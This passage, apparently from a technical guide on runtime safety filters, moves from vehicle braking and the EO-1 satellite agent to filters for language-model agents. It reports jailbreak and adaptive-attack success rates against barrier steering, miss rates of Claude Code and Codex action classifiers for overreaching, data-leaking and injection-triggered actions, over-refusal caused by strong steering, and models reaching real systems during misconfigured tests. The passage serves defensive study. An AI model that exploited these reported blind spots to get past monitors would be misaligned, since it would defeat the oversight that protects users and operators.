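The same analysis includes a scenario in which every component meets its specification and the combination is too slow. A robot has 15 people and 8 other robots around it, and the total delay reaches 116 ms. The safety requirement is a stop command within 100 ms of detecting a person inside the braking distance in 95% of cases, and within 150 ms in all of them. A single delay of 116 ms would be acceptable, but a crowded warehouse could make it typical. (The slides list this scenario under a constraint on restricted zones, but the limit it exceeds is the 100 ms one.)

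At 2 m/s, the extra 16 ms adds only 3 cm to the stopping distance, so this delay alone would rarely hurt anyone. The scenario matters because no test of a single component could have revealed it. However, it comes from an analysis, and Negri reports no measurements from a working fleet.

Limits stated as percentages make the problem worse. If three components each independently finish on time in 95% of cycles, all three do so in only 86%. In practice they are unlikely to be independent, because the same crowd can slow several components at once.

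The braking filter could fail in a similar way. Its response time of 50 ms included up to 10 ms of waiting for the vehicle's data network. If the agent sends camera images over the same network and the wait grows to 30 ms, the response time becomes 70 ms. The total from the margin calculation then rises from 0.8 m to 1.0 m, which uses up the whole margin. Testers can find this problem in a bench test only if they reproduce the agent's network traffic as well as its processor load.

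### Two filters on one set of brakes

Suppose another supplier adds a filter against rear-end collisions, which limits braking to 3 m/s² whenever a car follows closely. Each filter passes its own tests, but when an obstacle appears ahead while a car is close behind, the result depends on the order in which the integrator connected the filters. If the rear-end filter comes last, it weakens the braking, and the vehicle can hit the obstacle as in the wet-road example. If the obstacle filter comes last, the vehicle stops in time, but the car behind may run into it.

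Two separate filters do not report the conflict here, because each checks only its own constraint and finds an action that satisfies it, whereas a single filter with both constraints would report infeasibility. The team therefore needs a written ranking of the hazards, like the one for the F-16's ground collision system, and tests that trigger both filters at once.

### An agent that leaves the braking to the filter

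An agent that trains with the filter switched on can learn to rely on it, especially if developers reward the agent for finishing its route quickly. The filter prevents collisions, so the agent never incurs the penalty for colliding.

The earlier risk calculation assumed one critical event in 10,000 hours. An agent that leaves all the braking to the filter might cause ten such events per hour. With the other factors unchanged, the rate of severe injuries would rise from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻² per hour, or one every 100 hours.

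Violations may stay at zero for a while even if the agent is coming to depend on the filter, so the team has to check how often the filter intervenes. It can also run the agent in simulation with the filter's output disconnected and count how often the agent brakes by itself. To prevent this dependence, developers can penalise interventions during training or switch the filter off in some training runs. The training data should contain both the proposed and the executed action. If the data contain only the proposed action, the agent could learn that accelerating toward an obstacle slows the vehicle down.

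### Stuck at a safe point

A filter can satisfy its constraint at all times and still prevent the agent from finishing its task. For example, a robot that follows velocity commands may head straight for a target behind a round pillar, along a line through the pillar's centre. A CBF filter slows the robot to a stop at the pillar's edge, because the proposed velocity there points straight into the pillar and the closest permitted velocity is zero. Control theorists call such a resting point away from the target an undesired equilibrium. The log contains no violation or infeasibility.

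The robot rarely stays stuck at a round pillar for long, because any small sideways offset gives the proposed velocity a component along the edge, which carries the robot around the pillar. A team that tests only with pillars would miss the worse case of a wide, flat wall. There, the proposed velocity always draws the robot toward the point on the wall nearest the target, even after someone pushes the robot sideways.

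The tester therefore needs a way to detect a lack of progress, such as an alarm that goes off when the robot moves less than 10 cm in 30 seconds while the filter keeps changing its commands. The filter usually can't solve the problem itself, since finding a way around the wall is the agent's job. The agent can do this only if it receives the filter's status report and its developers have trained or programmed it to respond to it.

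### States that grow while the constraint holds

A more dangerous version of this problem can occur with a two-wheeled balancing robot. To brake, the robot first has to roll its wheels forward a little so that its body leans back. A filter that keeps the wheels behind a line can block this roll, and the robot then falls over with its wheels still behind the line.

Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, work out when a CBF filter has this effect. They look at the internal state, meaning the part of the plant's state that remains free once h and its constrained rates of change are fixed. For the balancing robot, this includes the lean of the body. Their smallest example has three state variables and one command u:

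dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = u

dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + x₂ + a·x₃

The filter has to keep x₁ at zero or more, so h = x₁, and x₃ is the internal state. Because u affects x₁ only through x₂, the filter uses a high-order CBF, which keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ non-negative. Their sum, 3x₁ + x₂, is exactly the term that drives x₃. With the filter on, this term can never be negative, so

dx₃/dt ≥ a·x₃

If a = −1, x₃ decays when nothing drives it. In the simulation, the filter corrected the controller slightly and the system still reached its target. If a = 1, any positive x₃ grows at least as fast as eᵗ. Starting from 0.1, it reaches at least about 15 after 5 seconds and 2,200 after 10, whatever the controller does, while x₁ stays within its limit. Without the filter, the same controller brought the system to rest for both values of a. Choi and colleagues conclude that a designer must not use this filter when a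 = 1.

The general result adapts the older control-theory idea of a minimum-phase plant, whose internal state settles by itself while a controller holds the output at zero. A CBF filter only keeps h from becoming negative, so it acts on the internal state like a push in only one direction. The CBF satisfies the new minimum-phase condition if some push of this kind can bring the internal state to rest. For linear plants with one actuator, that is possible exactly when the internal state settles without any push.

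Nonlinear plants give a filter more room to keep the whole system stable, but meeting the CBF condition does not guarantee stability. In a simulation of a pole on a moving cart, an ordinary CBF filter kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright while the cart drifted away. Choi and colleagues then designed a controller to stabilise the cart as well, but the cart still drifted when the decay rate in the CBF condition was 2. It stayed bounded when the rate was 10. The filter's tuning can therefore determine whether the rest of the system is stable, even though the safety proof holds at both rates.

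A second actuator can also help. When the researchers added a motor that turns the pole and a constraint that stabilises the cart, the pole reached its target angle and the cart stopped drifting. But the stability constraint can conflict with the safety constraint, and designers then usually relax stability, which brings the original problem back. The analysis also assumes unlimited actuators, so a real plant may have less freedom to act than the theorems imply.

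The braking vehicle doesn't have this problem, because its only other state is its speed, which falls whenever the filter brakes. For other plants, the tester should log every state and run the tests long enough to reveal slow growth. With a = 0.01, x₃ takes more than a minute to double, so a 20-second run would look harmless.

### Connecting in steps

The table below expands the later stages of the stage plan for the braking filter. Its thresholds are again illustrative.

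| Step | What the team logs | What stops the step | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the assumptions of use | Sensor errors, braking, response time and top speed on the real vehicle, with its load and software versions | Any value outside its assumption | The agent stays disconnected; the team replaces the part or recalculates the margin |
| Observe-only operation | State, h, proposed action, the filter's answer, slack and response time; every takeover by the safety driver | The agent fails to brake; the driver brakes for an obstacle that the filter missed; a cycle exceeds 50 ms; the filter would change more than 1 safe action in 1,000 | The driver takes over and the team disconnects the agent; the cause determines which earlier stage to repeat |
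| Enforcement at up to 3 m/s | The same, plus measured deceleration, time at a standstill and the agent's next actions | A violation; an unneeded hard stop; 30 seconds without progress on a clear route; twice as many interventions per hour as in observe-only operation | A safety driver boards first, then the filter returns to observe-only |
| Wider domain | The same, separately for each speed | Any of the above; more than one failure of the agent to brake in 1,000 hours | The previous speed limit |

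The team confirms the assumptions with the agent's software running and the vehicle fully loaded. It can measure all of them directly except the agent's failure rate, which it needs the 3,000 hours of observe-only operation to estimate.

At 100 cycles per second, those hours produce about a billion records, so many teams will want to keep full detail only around interventions and summaries elsewhere. The filter's decisions have no effect in this mode, so if the agent brakes slightly too late, the log can show dozens of consecutive cycles in which the filter would override it. An active filter would have changed the vehicle's speed in the first of these cycles, and the states in the later ones would never have occurred. Counting each such run as one episode therefore gives a better estimate of how often the filter will step in than counting cycles.

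Observe-only operation also leaves the path from the filter to the brakes untested. Before giving the filter real authority, the team should repeat the drive toward the foam obstacle with the agent connected. At the same time, it should rehearse switching from enforcement back to observe-only. This switch removes the filter's protection, so a human has to be ready to brake before anyone makes it.

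The cause of a new problem is easier to find if the speed limit is raised from 3 to 6 m/s in steps of 1 m/s while the site and the agent stay the same. Enforcement is also the first stage that shows what happens after an intervention. In one of the unsafe actions in Negri's analysis, a robot starts moving again with a person 0.8 m away because the perception system's confidence has recovered.

Negri proposes a similar sequence for the warehouse robots, with more than 10,000 simulated scenarios, a 30-day pilot with 10 robots, and six months with 120. If the robots ran around the clock, they would log 7,200 operating hours in the pilot and about half a million in the last phase. Ten robots can't reproduce the delay that appears with 50, so the pilot could pass and the problem would first appear in the last phase. The team would have to simulate the missing robots' network traffic during the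 pilot, or add robots in smaller steps.

### An agent in command of a satellite

NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite (EO-1) went through most of these steps. The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, developed at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, is an agent that searches images on board for events such as eruptions and floods, and points the satellite at them again. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) describes the agent's three layers. A planner schedules activities over tens of minutes, an executive turns them into commands within seconds, and the satellite's existing flight software carries them out.

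The flight software acts as the safety filter. It rejects dangerous commands from any source, treating the agent's commands like those from the ground, and can put the satellite into a safe mode. Engineers had tested it separately before the agent was added. All of the agent's commands pass through one software bridge, which operators can close.

Each layer also checks the one above it. The Hyperion camera, for example, overheats if it runs for more than 19 minutes. Operators check that each "on" command is followed in time by an "off" command, the planner schedules the two together, the executive switches the camera off if it runs too long, and the flight software does so as a last resort. The team did not consider the flight software foolproof and wanted the agent to avoid dangerous states.

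Testing every combination of 36 parameters, even at two values each, would have taken more than 68 billion runs, each lasting a few hours. The team instead started from a typical week of operations and varied the parameters around it, mostly within the normal range but sometimes into failure conditions. It also changed the satellite's state unexpectedly during runs. The tests covered more than six years of simulated operation in the first six months. A separate safety monitor, designed without knowledge of the agent's internal models, checked the actual commands against the safety rules.

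A software version could fly only after running without an identified failure for one simulated year on workstations, one month on single-board computers and one week on the flight testbeds. By the calculation used for the braking filter, a year without failures rules out rates above about three a year, while a week rules out only rates above about three a week. The flight testbeds were the most realistic computers but gave the weakest statistical evidence, because they could not run faster than real time.

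For the flight itself, Chien, Cichy and colleagues, in *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*, planned four stages. The executive would first run on board with its commands diverted to the ground for review. The satellite would then execute sequences that the agent had generated on the ground. Next, the whole agent would run in shadow mode, and finally it would take command. The plan set full authority for July 2003, but progress was slower:

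| Date | Milestone in flight |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | First test of cloud detection on board |
| May 2003 | Test of the command path from the agent to the flight software |
| July 2003 | Execution of command sequences that the planner generated on the ground |
| August 2003 | Upload of the full agent |
| October 2003 | First calibration image and downlink under the agent's command |
| January 2004 | First autonomous science observation |
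| April 2004 | First follow-up observation based on the agent's own image analysis |

This list from Cichy and colleagues has no entry for shadow mode, so it doesn't show whether that stage took place as planned. The order of the milestones still follows the principle of staged authority, since the agent started with a harmless task, a calibration image, and was allowed to choose its own targets last.

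NASA JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* counts the technology as fully validated in May 2004, after 20 onboard experiments that covered four kinds of task five times each. Even 20 flawless runs would exclude only failure rates above 14%, so the case for safety rested mainly on the layers below the agent and on the ground tests. In November 2004 the agent became the satellite's primary operations system, and by August 2005 it had completed more than 3,000 further data acquisitions. NASA JPL credits it with savings of about $1 million a year. NASA JPL's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb* reports that the agent operated the satellite until 2017, taking more than 67,000 images and issuing about 3 million commands.

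The flight also produced failures that the ground tests had missed. Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005), in *Safe Agents in Space*, describe four:

- In April 2004, a timing bug in the flight software made a successful processing step look like a failure. The planner had already released the next step, but the executive blocked it.
- In July 2004, the executive refused to switch on a transmitter because its voltage was outside the permitted range. The voltage is meaningful only once the transmitter is on. The testbed had no transmitter and always reported the "on" value.
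- In January 2005, operators switched the transmitter on for an unscheduled contact. The planner found a conflict with its own schedule and deleted the next contact, although the operators soon switched the transmitter off again.
- In February 2005, a heavily loaded processor delayed the report that an instrument cover had closed, so the executive repeated the command.

All four were unneeded interventions, and none endangered the satellite, but the mission lost some science data and a ground contact. Three of the causes match the mechanisms described earlier: a false assumption about the transmitter, two authorities controlling the same equipment, and a delay under load. Tran and colleagues say that the most common errors were in the agent's model of the satellite, and that testing missed many of them because the mission lacked a realistic testbed.

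In two of the four cases, the team responded by removing a constraint. This was probably right, as the voltage rule was wrong and the team judged that dropping the other rule posed no risk. But removing a constraint changes the filter, so validation has to restart from a stage well before observe-only operation.

### Replacing the agent

The rule for repeating stages requires validation to restart at observe-only operation for each new version of the agent. The table shows why this applies to the braking filter when the vehicle and its operating domain stay the same.

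| Earlier result | After a change of agent |
|---|---|
| Proof that the safe set is forward invariant | Survives; it covers every proposed action |
| Isolated simulation of the filter's code | Survives |
| Sensor errors and braking | Survive, as long as the new agent doesn't carry heavier loads |
| Response time | Survives if the agent has its own computer and network; otherwise the team repeats the test under the new load |
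| Conflicts with other filters | A repeat is necessary if the new agent comes with protective software of its own |
| No undesired equilibria, all other states bounded | The team repeats the tests, unless a proof covers every agent |
| The agent's rate of failing to brake | The team measures it again |
| Unneeded interventions | The team measures them again |
| Hours of limited authority | They start again from zero, though discoveries about the site remain useful |

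The row on equilibria and bounded states is easy to overlook because these look like properties of the filter. Choi and colleagues note that their main theorem shows only that some controller can keep the filtered system bounded. A particular controller may fail to do so, depending on the commands it sends. A clean run with the old agent is therefore little evidence of how the system will behave with the new one. Similarly, the Guardrails flights with a human pilot don't show how smoothly the jet would fly under an AI agent. The negative result does carry over, since no agent can keep the state bounded in the example with a = 1 once x₃ is positive.

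A team can save vehicle time by first feeding the old observe-only recordings to the new agent. If the old agent started braking 8 m before an obstacle and the new one proposes to continue at full speed, the team will see the difference within minutes. As with any recording, the comparison is valid only until the two agents' actions differ noticeably.

The old agent's test hours don't transfer to the new one. If the old agent drove 3,000 hours without failing to brake and the new one has driven 300, the team may not claim 3,300. The 300 hours rule out only failure rates above about one in 100 hours, which is ten times the limit. Until the new agent has completed its own 3,000 hours, the team should keep the old agent ready to reinstall, because the old agent's results remain valid as long as the vehicle, the filter and the site haven't changed.

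## Filters for language-model agents

The satellite's flight software could reject a dangerous command because engineers had written down what every command does. A language-model agent acts through code it writes and through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, for example to delete a file or pay an invoice. Some of these actions are as predictable as switching off a camera, but for many others nobody has equations that predict the result, and people can disagree about whether it is harmful.

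### What the braking example had and most tool calls lack

A few digital tasks fit the earlier mathematics well. Suppose an agent may spend up to €500. The state is the money left, h, and a purchase at price p lowers h by p. A filter that rejects every purchase with p greater than h keeps h from becoming negative, whatever the agent proposes.

Even in this filter, h must subtract every payment the agent has already promised, just as the vehicle's h subtracts the distance the vehicle needs to stop. If the agent signs a twelve-month contract at €45 a month, the first payment leaves €455, but the contract commits the agent to €540. A filter that checks only the balance approves the contract, and the money runs out in the twelfth month, when it is too late to cancel.

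For most tool calls, the filter has less information to judge by. Whether deleting a branch of a code repository does harm depends on who else uses the branch, whether a copy exists, and what the user meant by "clean up". The filter usually has only a text description of part of the situation, and there is no formula for predicting how the situation will change.

Language-model agents also often lack a good backup controller. The usual fallback is to block the action, which is safe when the action would have deleted a file. But if a filter lets an agent shut down an old server and then blocks the command that starts the new one, the website stays offline.

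A team therefore has to decide first which hazards a filter can cover. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes that a requirement suits a run-time filter if the filter can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is clear-cut, and the harm would be hard to undo. For a purchasing agent, a list of approved vendors and human approval for orders above €5,000 both qualify. A requirement that the agent rank suppliers fairly does not, so Koch assigns it to design, audits and human review. Koch has not tested this rubric on real deployments.

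### Fixed rules on declared actions

A fixed-rule filter compares the name and arguments of a tool call with lists and limits. Engineers can prove that the filter blocks every call that breaks a rule if all calls pass through it, it applies the rules correctly, and each call does what its name and arguments indicate. The last condition is the least likely to hold. The arguments of a payment call include the amount, but those of a call that runs a script indicate almost nothing about what the script will do.

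The proof also covers only single calls, and Koch warns that harmless steps can add up to an unacceptable sequence. Under the €5,000 rule, an agent could place two €3,000 orders with the same vendor without needing approval. To prevent this, the filter has to keep a record of earlier orders and apply the limit to the total.

Rules can also block too much. In *AgentWall*, Aravind (2026) tested a filter that uses written rules to allow an action, deny it or ask the user. Its decisions took 0.2 ms on average, and 13 of 14 matched the expected outcome. In the other case, the filter should have asked the user whether to allow the deletion of a temporary folder. It denied the action because a rule against deleting the whole disk was written so broadly that it matched every path beginning with a slash. The tool's developer chose the 14 calls, which are too few to estimate how often such errors occur.

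### A gate for laboratory code

Code becomes easier to check when a simulator can work out its effects in advance. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, used this approach in a trapped-ion laboratory at Duke University. The laboratory holds charged atoms and molecules in place with electric fields and manipulates them with lasers, and faulty code can damage the apparatus. The agent, which runs on the model Claude Opus 4.8, writes whole control programs instead of choosing from prepared routines. It can reach the apparatus only through the filter, and each call needs an authorisation tied to its exact contents. The checks run in this order:

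1. A syntax screen looks for forbidden constructs, such as commands that reach the host computer.
2. A simulator on a separate machine runs the program and records every hardware operation it would perform.
3. The filter compares each operation with limits that the operator has set for that device, such as a maximum voltage. A single value outside its limits blocks the program.
4. A human operator decides the cases that the automatic checks leave open, along with sensitive operations such as switching off the field that holds the ions.

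Because the gate lacks a model, Wang, Qi and colleagues guarantee only that no program drives a declared device past its limit. Nobody can tell from a program whether its experiment makes sense, but the simulator can compute which voltages the program would set.

The team then attacked its own filter on a second system at the University of Maryland, where the real control hardware ran without ions. The campaign used 1,932 programs, written by a language model or by hand, and about 250 further tests, mainly of the authorisation system. Each program had a predicted outcome, which the team compared with the filter's decision. The filter blocked every program whose intended actions exceeded a limit, even when the excess built up gradually over a loop. It also approved all 631 programs in a control set of realistic calibrations.

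Wang, Qi and colleagues attribute many of the attacks that got through to a deliberate division of responsibility, since the filter ignores devices that the operator has not declared and cannot detect when a limit is too high. They also acknowledge gaps in the syntax screen, the simulator's realism and the review's coverage of the ways a program can run. Their guarantee is meant for an agent that makes mistakes, not for a determined attacker.

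The simulator also cannot fully check programs that react to measurements, because it follows only one of the possible branches. Twenty yes-or-no measurements would create more than a million branches. The laboratory's calibrations avoid this problem by fixing every operation in advance. The agent built them in five stages and needed the operator's advice in only one, so the filter was permissive enough for the agent to do this work.

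### What 631 clean results allow

The formula for failure-free trials shows that 631 approvals in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only false-rejection rates above about 0.47%. At that rate, a 50-action task has a 0.9953⁵⁰, or 0.79, probability of finishing without a false rejection, so the filter could still interrupt about a fifth of such tasks. The team would need about 15,000 approvals in a row to show that it interrupts fewer than 1 in 100.

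Wang, Qi and colleagues attribute the clean result to the filter's use of fixed limits, with no language model involved. This makes its decisions repeatable but not necessarily correct, as the rule about the slash shows. False rejections would also cluster, because a filter that wrongly rejects a program once will reject it every time. One laboratory might be unable to run a program it needs every day, while another never notices a problem.

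The control set also contains only the kind of work the filter was built for. The syntax screen is designed to reject experiments whose steps depend on their own measurements, including legitimate ones. The false-rejection rate could therefore be much higher in a laboratory that runs such experiments.

### Guardrails trained on consequences

When no simulator can check an action at run time, a filter can learn from simulated consequences beforehand. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a small language model to act as both monitor and backup controller. It reads a text description of the situation and estimates

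V(z) = max over π of ( min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t) )

Here z is the agent's text-based record of the situation, π is a way of choosing actions, s_t is the true state at time t, and ℓ is the distance to failure. V is the smallest distance to failure that would occur if the agent acted as safely as possible from now on. For the braking vehicle, V equals h.

During training, the simulator supplies the true distances, and the model learns the value Q of each action from the rule

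Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(s₊) + γ·min{ ℓ(s₊), max over a₊ of Q(z₊, a₊) }

The plus sign marks the next step, and γ is a number below one that lets the learning converge. The minimum matters most because a good later state can't make up for an earlier collision.

Pandya and colleagues tested the guardrail in three simulated domains. In the first, a car must steer around obstacles to reach a goal, and the language model receives only a text description of the scene. The table shows how each system performed when it chose every action itself.

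| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference filter with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Learned guardrail | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's verdicts about single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, instructed to act as a safety filter | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The guardrail comes close to the reference, which is impressive for a filter that works from text. But when an action led to a state from which the guardrail's own recovery failed, its monitor detected the danger in only 56% of cases. The monitor overestimates how well the backup controller can recover, and this kind of error makes a filter unsafe.

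Pandya and colleagues also tested the same guardrail on three language-model drivers of different sizes and compared it with a flag-and-block filter, a version of the safety classifier LlamaGuard that they had retrained for the driving task. The flag-and-block filter had the lowest failure rate, but only because a refusal ended the simulation before the crash, whereas a real car would have kept moving. No more cars reached the goal with this filter than without one.

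Adding a backup controller to LlamaGuard barely helped, because the classifier had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a failure. It often warned of a failure too late to steer away. The one-step traffic filters failed for much the same reason. The learned guardrail reached the goal most often with all three drivers.

The other two domains provide weaker evidence. In the second, a shopping agent had to bring a cart below $50 by removing at most five items. The guardrail succeeded with 7 of 8 starting carts, as did the unmodified GPT-4o, while the small model it was based on succeeded with 5. Eight carts are too few to distinguish these results. The task also hardly needs a learned filter, since a few lines of code could reach the lowest possible total by removing the five most expensive items.

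In the third domain, the guardrail advised a simulated human driver, whose failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. For a driver who responded only to urgent advice, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The guardrail received the correct action in advance, so this experiment tested only whether it could phrase the advice persuasively.

Training such a guardrail requires a simulator that reliably detects harm. Pandya and colleagues call building one an open problem for many kinds of agent. It is much harder to simulate what happens when an agent sends a customer a badly worded email than to simulate a car.

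### Barriers on a model's internal states

Another line of work applies CBFs inside the language model. At each token, which is a word or part of a word, the model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, collected hidden states from harmless and harmful responses and trained neural networks to tell them apart. Each network computes a number b, which should be positive for harmless text and negative for harmful text. If b becomes negative while the model is writing, the method shifts the hidden state as little as possible so that

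∇b(z_t)·u ≥ −α·b(z_t)

where z_t is the current hidden state and u is the change from the previous one. This has the same form as the constraint in the braking filter. It filters the text that the model writes, not tool calls, though a tool call is also text at this point.

The method works well against known attacks. Tran, Verma and colleagues tested it against nine ways of tricking a model into harmful answers, using harmful requests kept out of the training data. Across four models, the attacks succeeded in 6% to 51% of cases without steering and in at most 1.3% with it. Each correction took 2.4 ms per token, compared with 191 ms for the closest earlier method.

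An adaptive attack, which searches for weaknesses in the defended model, was harder to stop. It still succeeded in 1.6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. Stronger steering helped, but at a cost. These are the results for Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of the four:

| Steering strength α | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7 |
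| 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7 |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2 |
| 1.0 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8 |

At the highest setting, the model refuses about three quarters of the harmless prompts in a test designed to provoke such refusals. Even at α = 0.01, the setting used for the main results, its score on a mathematics test fell from 24.9 to 13.0. The other three models lost less than two points, so the claim that steering preserves usefulness holds only for those three.

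The method can also combine several barriers, for instance one for violence and one for privacy:

B = −(1/κ)·ln( Σ e^(−κ·b_k) )

B is never larger than the smallest b_k, so keeping B non-negative satisfies every barrier. With 14 barriers, one for each category of harm, the share of harmful responses fell from 22.8% to 0.9%, versus an average of 4.7% with a single barrier. However, the filter can steer when it doesn't need to. For example, with κ = 100 and all 14 barriers at 0.02, every barrier is satisfied, but B is about −0.006, so the filter intervenes.

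### What "guarantee" means when the barrier is learned

Tran, Verma and colleagues prove that steering keeps the hidden state inside the learned safe set, at least locally, and moves it back if it is outside. They say this helps only if the learned barrier captures what people mean by harm.

The proof assumes that the filter can move the hidden state in any direction by any amount. Under this assumption, nearly any smooth function with a nonzero slope satisfies the CBF condition, just as almost any collision rule looks valid for the robots without inertia in Kim's tutorial. A network trained on randomly shuffled labels would also satisfy the theorem, although it would provide no protection. For the braking vehicle, the condition did exclude some candidates, such as the distance itself, because the brakes were limited.

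The assumed dynamics also only approximate how the model computes its next hidden state for a single token, and the theorem doesn't cover the whole response. Even under this approximation, recovery can be slow. With α = 0.01, a violation shrinks by about 1% per token, so about half of it remains after 69 tokens.

How well b matches real harm has to be measured, and ordinary test data probably overstate the match. A filter that changes the hidden state as little as possible tends to leave it near b = 0, where the classifier is least certain, and an attacker searches for states that the classifier gets wrong. On one model, Gemma-2-9B, none of the nine known attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 53% of cases, with large differences between runs.

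A claim about a learned filter should therefore include the theorem, which is about the number b, and the measured rate at which b is wrong. It should also list the kinds of input that the measurement covers.

### Action classifiers in coding agents

Developers have begun to publish error rates for filters in everyday use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Fixed rules first allow harmless actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. A second language model then evaluates all other actions based on the user's messages and the proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or tool outputs, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

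The classifier has a fast first stage that flags anything suspicious and a slower second stage that reconsiders what the first has flagged. The second stage cuts wrong blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. But it also raises the share of missed dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17% in real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The full classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

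The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The risk also grows with each dangerous action an agent attempts. If it attempts four and the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each one, at least one gets through about half the time.

Anthropic found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a set of changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history. No limit on a declared action can settle such a case, because the same command is fine if the user asked for it. Human approval is also imperfect, as users accept 93% of the requests they see.

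OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on fixed limits. It works inside a sandbox, an area with restricted access to files and the network, and has to ask before it does anything outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that answers these requests in place of the user. According to OpenAI's documentation, this reviewer cannot widen the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue.

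The table applies the 50-action calculation to all three filters and treats every denial by the Codex reviewer as a mistake, which is the worst case.

| Filter | Wrong blocks per action | Tasks of 50 actions with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Trapped-ion gate | 0 observed, up to 0.47% possible | Up to 21% |
| Claude Code, first stage alone | 8.5% | 99% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 0.4% | 18% |
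| Codex reviewer | 0.07% | 3% |

Codex's figure is low mainly because the sandbox leaves the reviewer few decisions. The reviewer denies 0.9% of the requests that reach it, which is higher than Claude Code's rate, although the two samples aren't directly comparable. A wrong block also does less harm if the agent can recover. Claude Code's agent receives the reason for the block and tries another way, and the system stops it only after 3 denials in a row or 20 in total.

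On artificial test cases, the Codex reviewer caught 90.3% of the actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 99.3% of the actions triggered by planted instructions. The second figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering also count, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of those misses minor. They don't expect such systems to ever give deterministic guarantees, and they warn that the reviewer doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions.

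Borderline cases are much harder to filter. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test with tasks in which permitted and forbidden targets lay close together. Claude Code's filter let through 115 of 142 overreaching actions, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones. Some of the overreaching actions never reached the classifier because the fixed rules had already allowed them, but the classifier still missed 70% of those it judged. The test was designed to be difficult, so these results don't predict error rates in everyday use.

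As with the braking filter, a team has to measure these rates again for each new agent. The filter can change too. Daniel Vaughan (2026), who writes a blog about Codex, reports that new instructions for the Codex reviewer in July 2026 led it to treat ordinary code uploads as data theft, and that OpenAI withdrew the instructions. If his account is right, running the new instructions in observe-only mode on real traffic for a few days would probably have revealed the problem before users noticed it.

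Use of the classifier is still growing quickly. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, makes it standard for individual and team plans, while large companies still have to turn it on themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's engineers found a denial in roughly 10% of their session records, but they didn't separate correct denials from incorrect ones.

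### The test environment as a safety component

Testing these filters often means provoking an agent into dangerous actions in an environment meant to be isolated. If the environment has an open connection to outside systems, the test itself can cause damage. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

A test environment therefore needs its own hazard, criteria and stage gate, like any other safety component. The hazard is that an action in the test affects a system outside it. For a coding agent, the gate might require that:

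- a harmless attempt to reach an outside address fails before every run;
- the environment contains no working passwords or keys for real systems;
- a second barrier, run by different people with a separate configuration, blocks outgoing traffic;
- an alarm stops the run as soon as either barrier registers an attempt to leave.

The agent's own caution should not count as a barrier, because an agent that has been told it is in an exercise may treat a real system as part of the exercise.

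The barriers also have to be independent. Suppose 1 configuration in 100 contains an error that opens a connection, and each of two checks misses such an error 1 time in 10. If the checks are independent, 1 configuration in 10,000 goes into use with an open connection. If both read the same faulty settings file, the figure can be as high as 1 in 1,000. Repeating the test adds no protection, because 10,000 runs from one faulty template all contain the same error.

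The trapped-ion laboratory took similar precautions. Its simulator ran on a separate machine, the attacks took place on hardware without ions, and the agent had no interface to the oven that supplies the atoms. The last measure is the simplest and probably the strongest, because it doesn't depend on any filter working.

Engineers in other fields set out such precautions in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, applies this idea to model training. Training needs the same care as testing because a model that learns by using tools acts before anyone has evaluated it. The safety case for a training run would have to list every route out of the environment, the barrier on each route, the latest test of that barrier, and who stops the run if a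 test fails.
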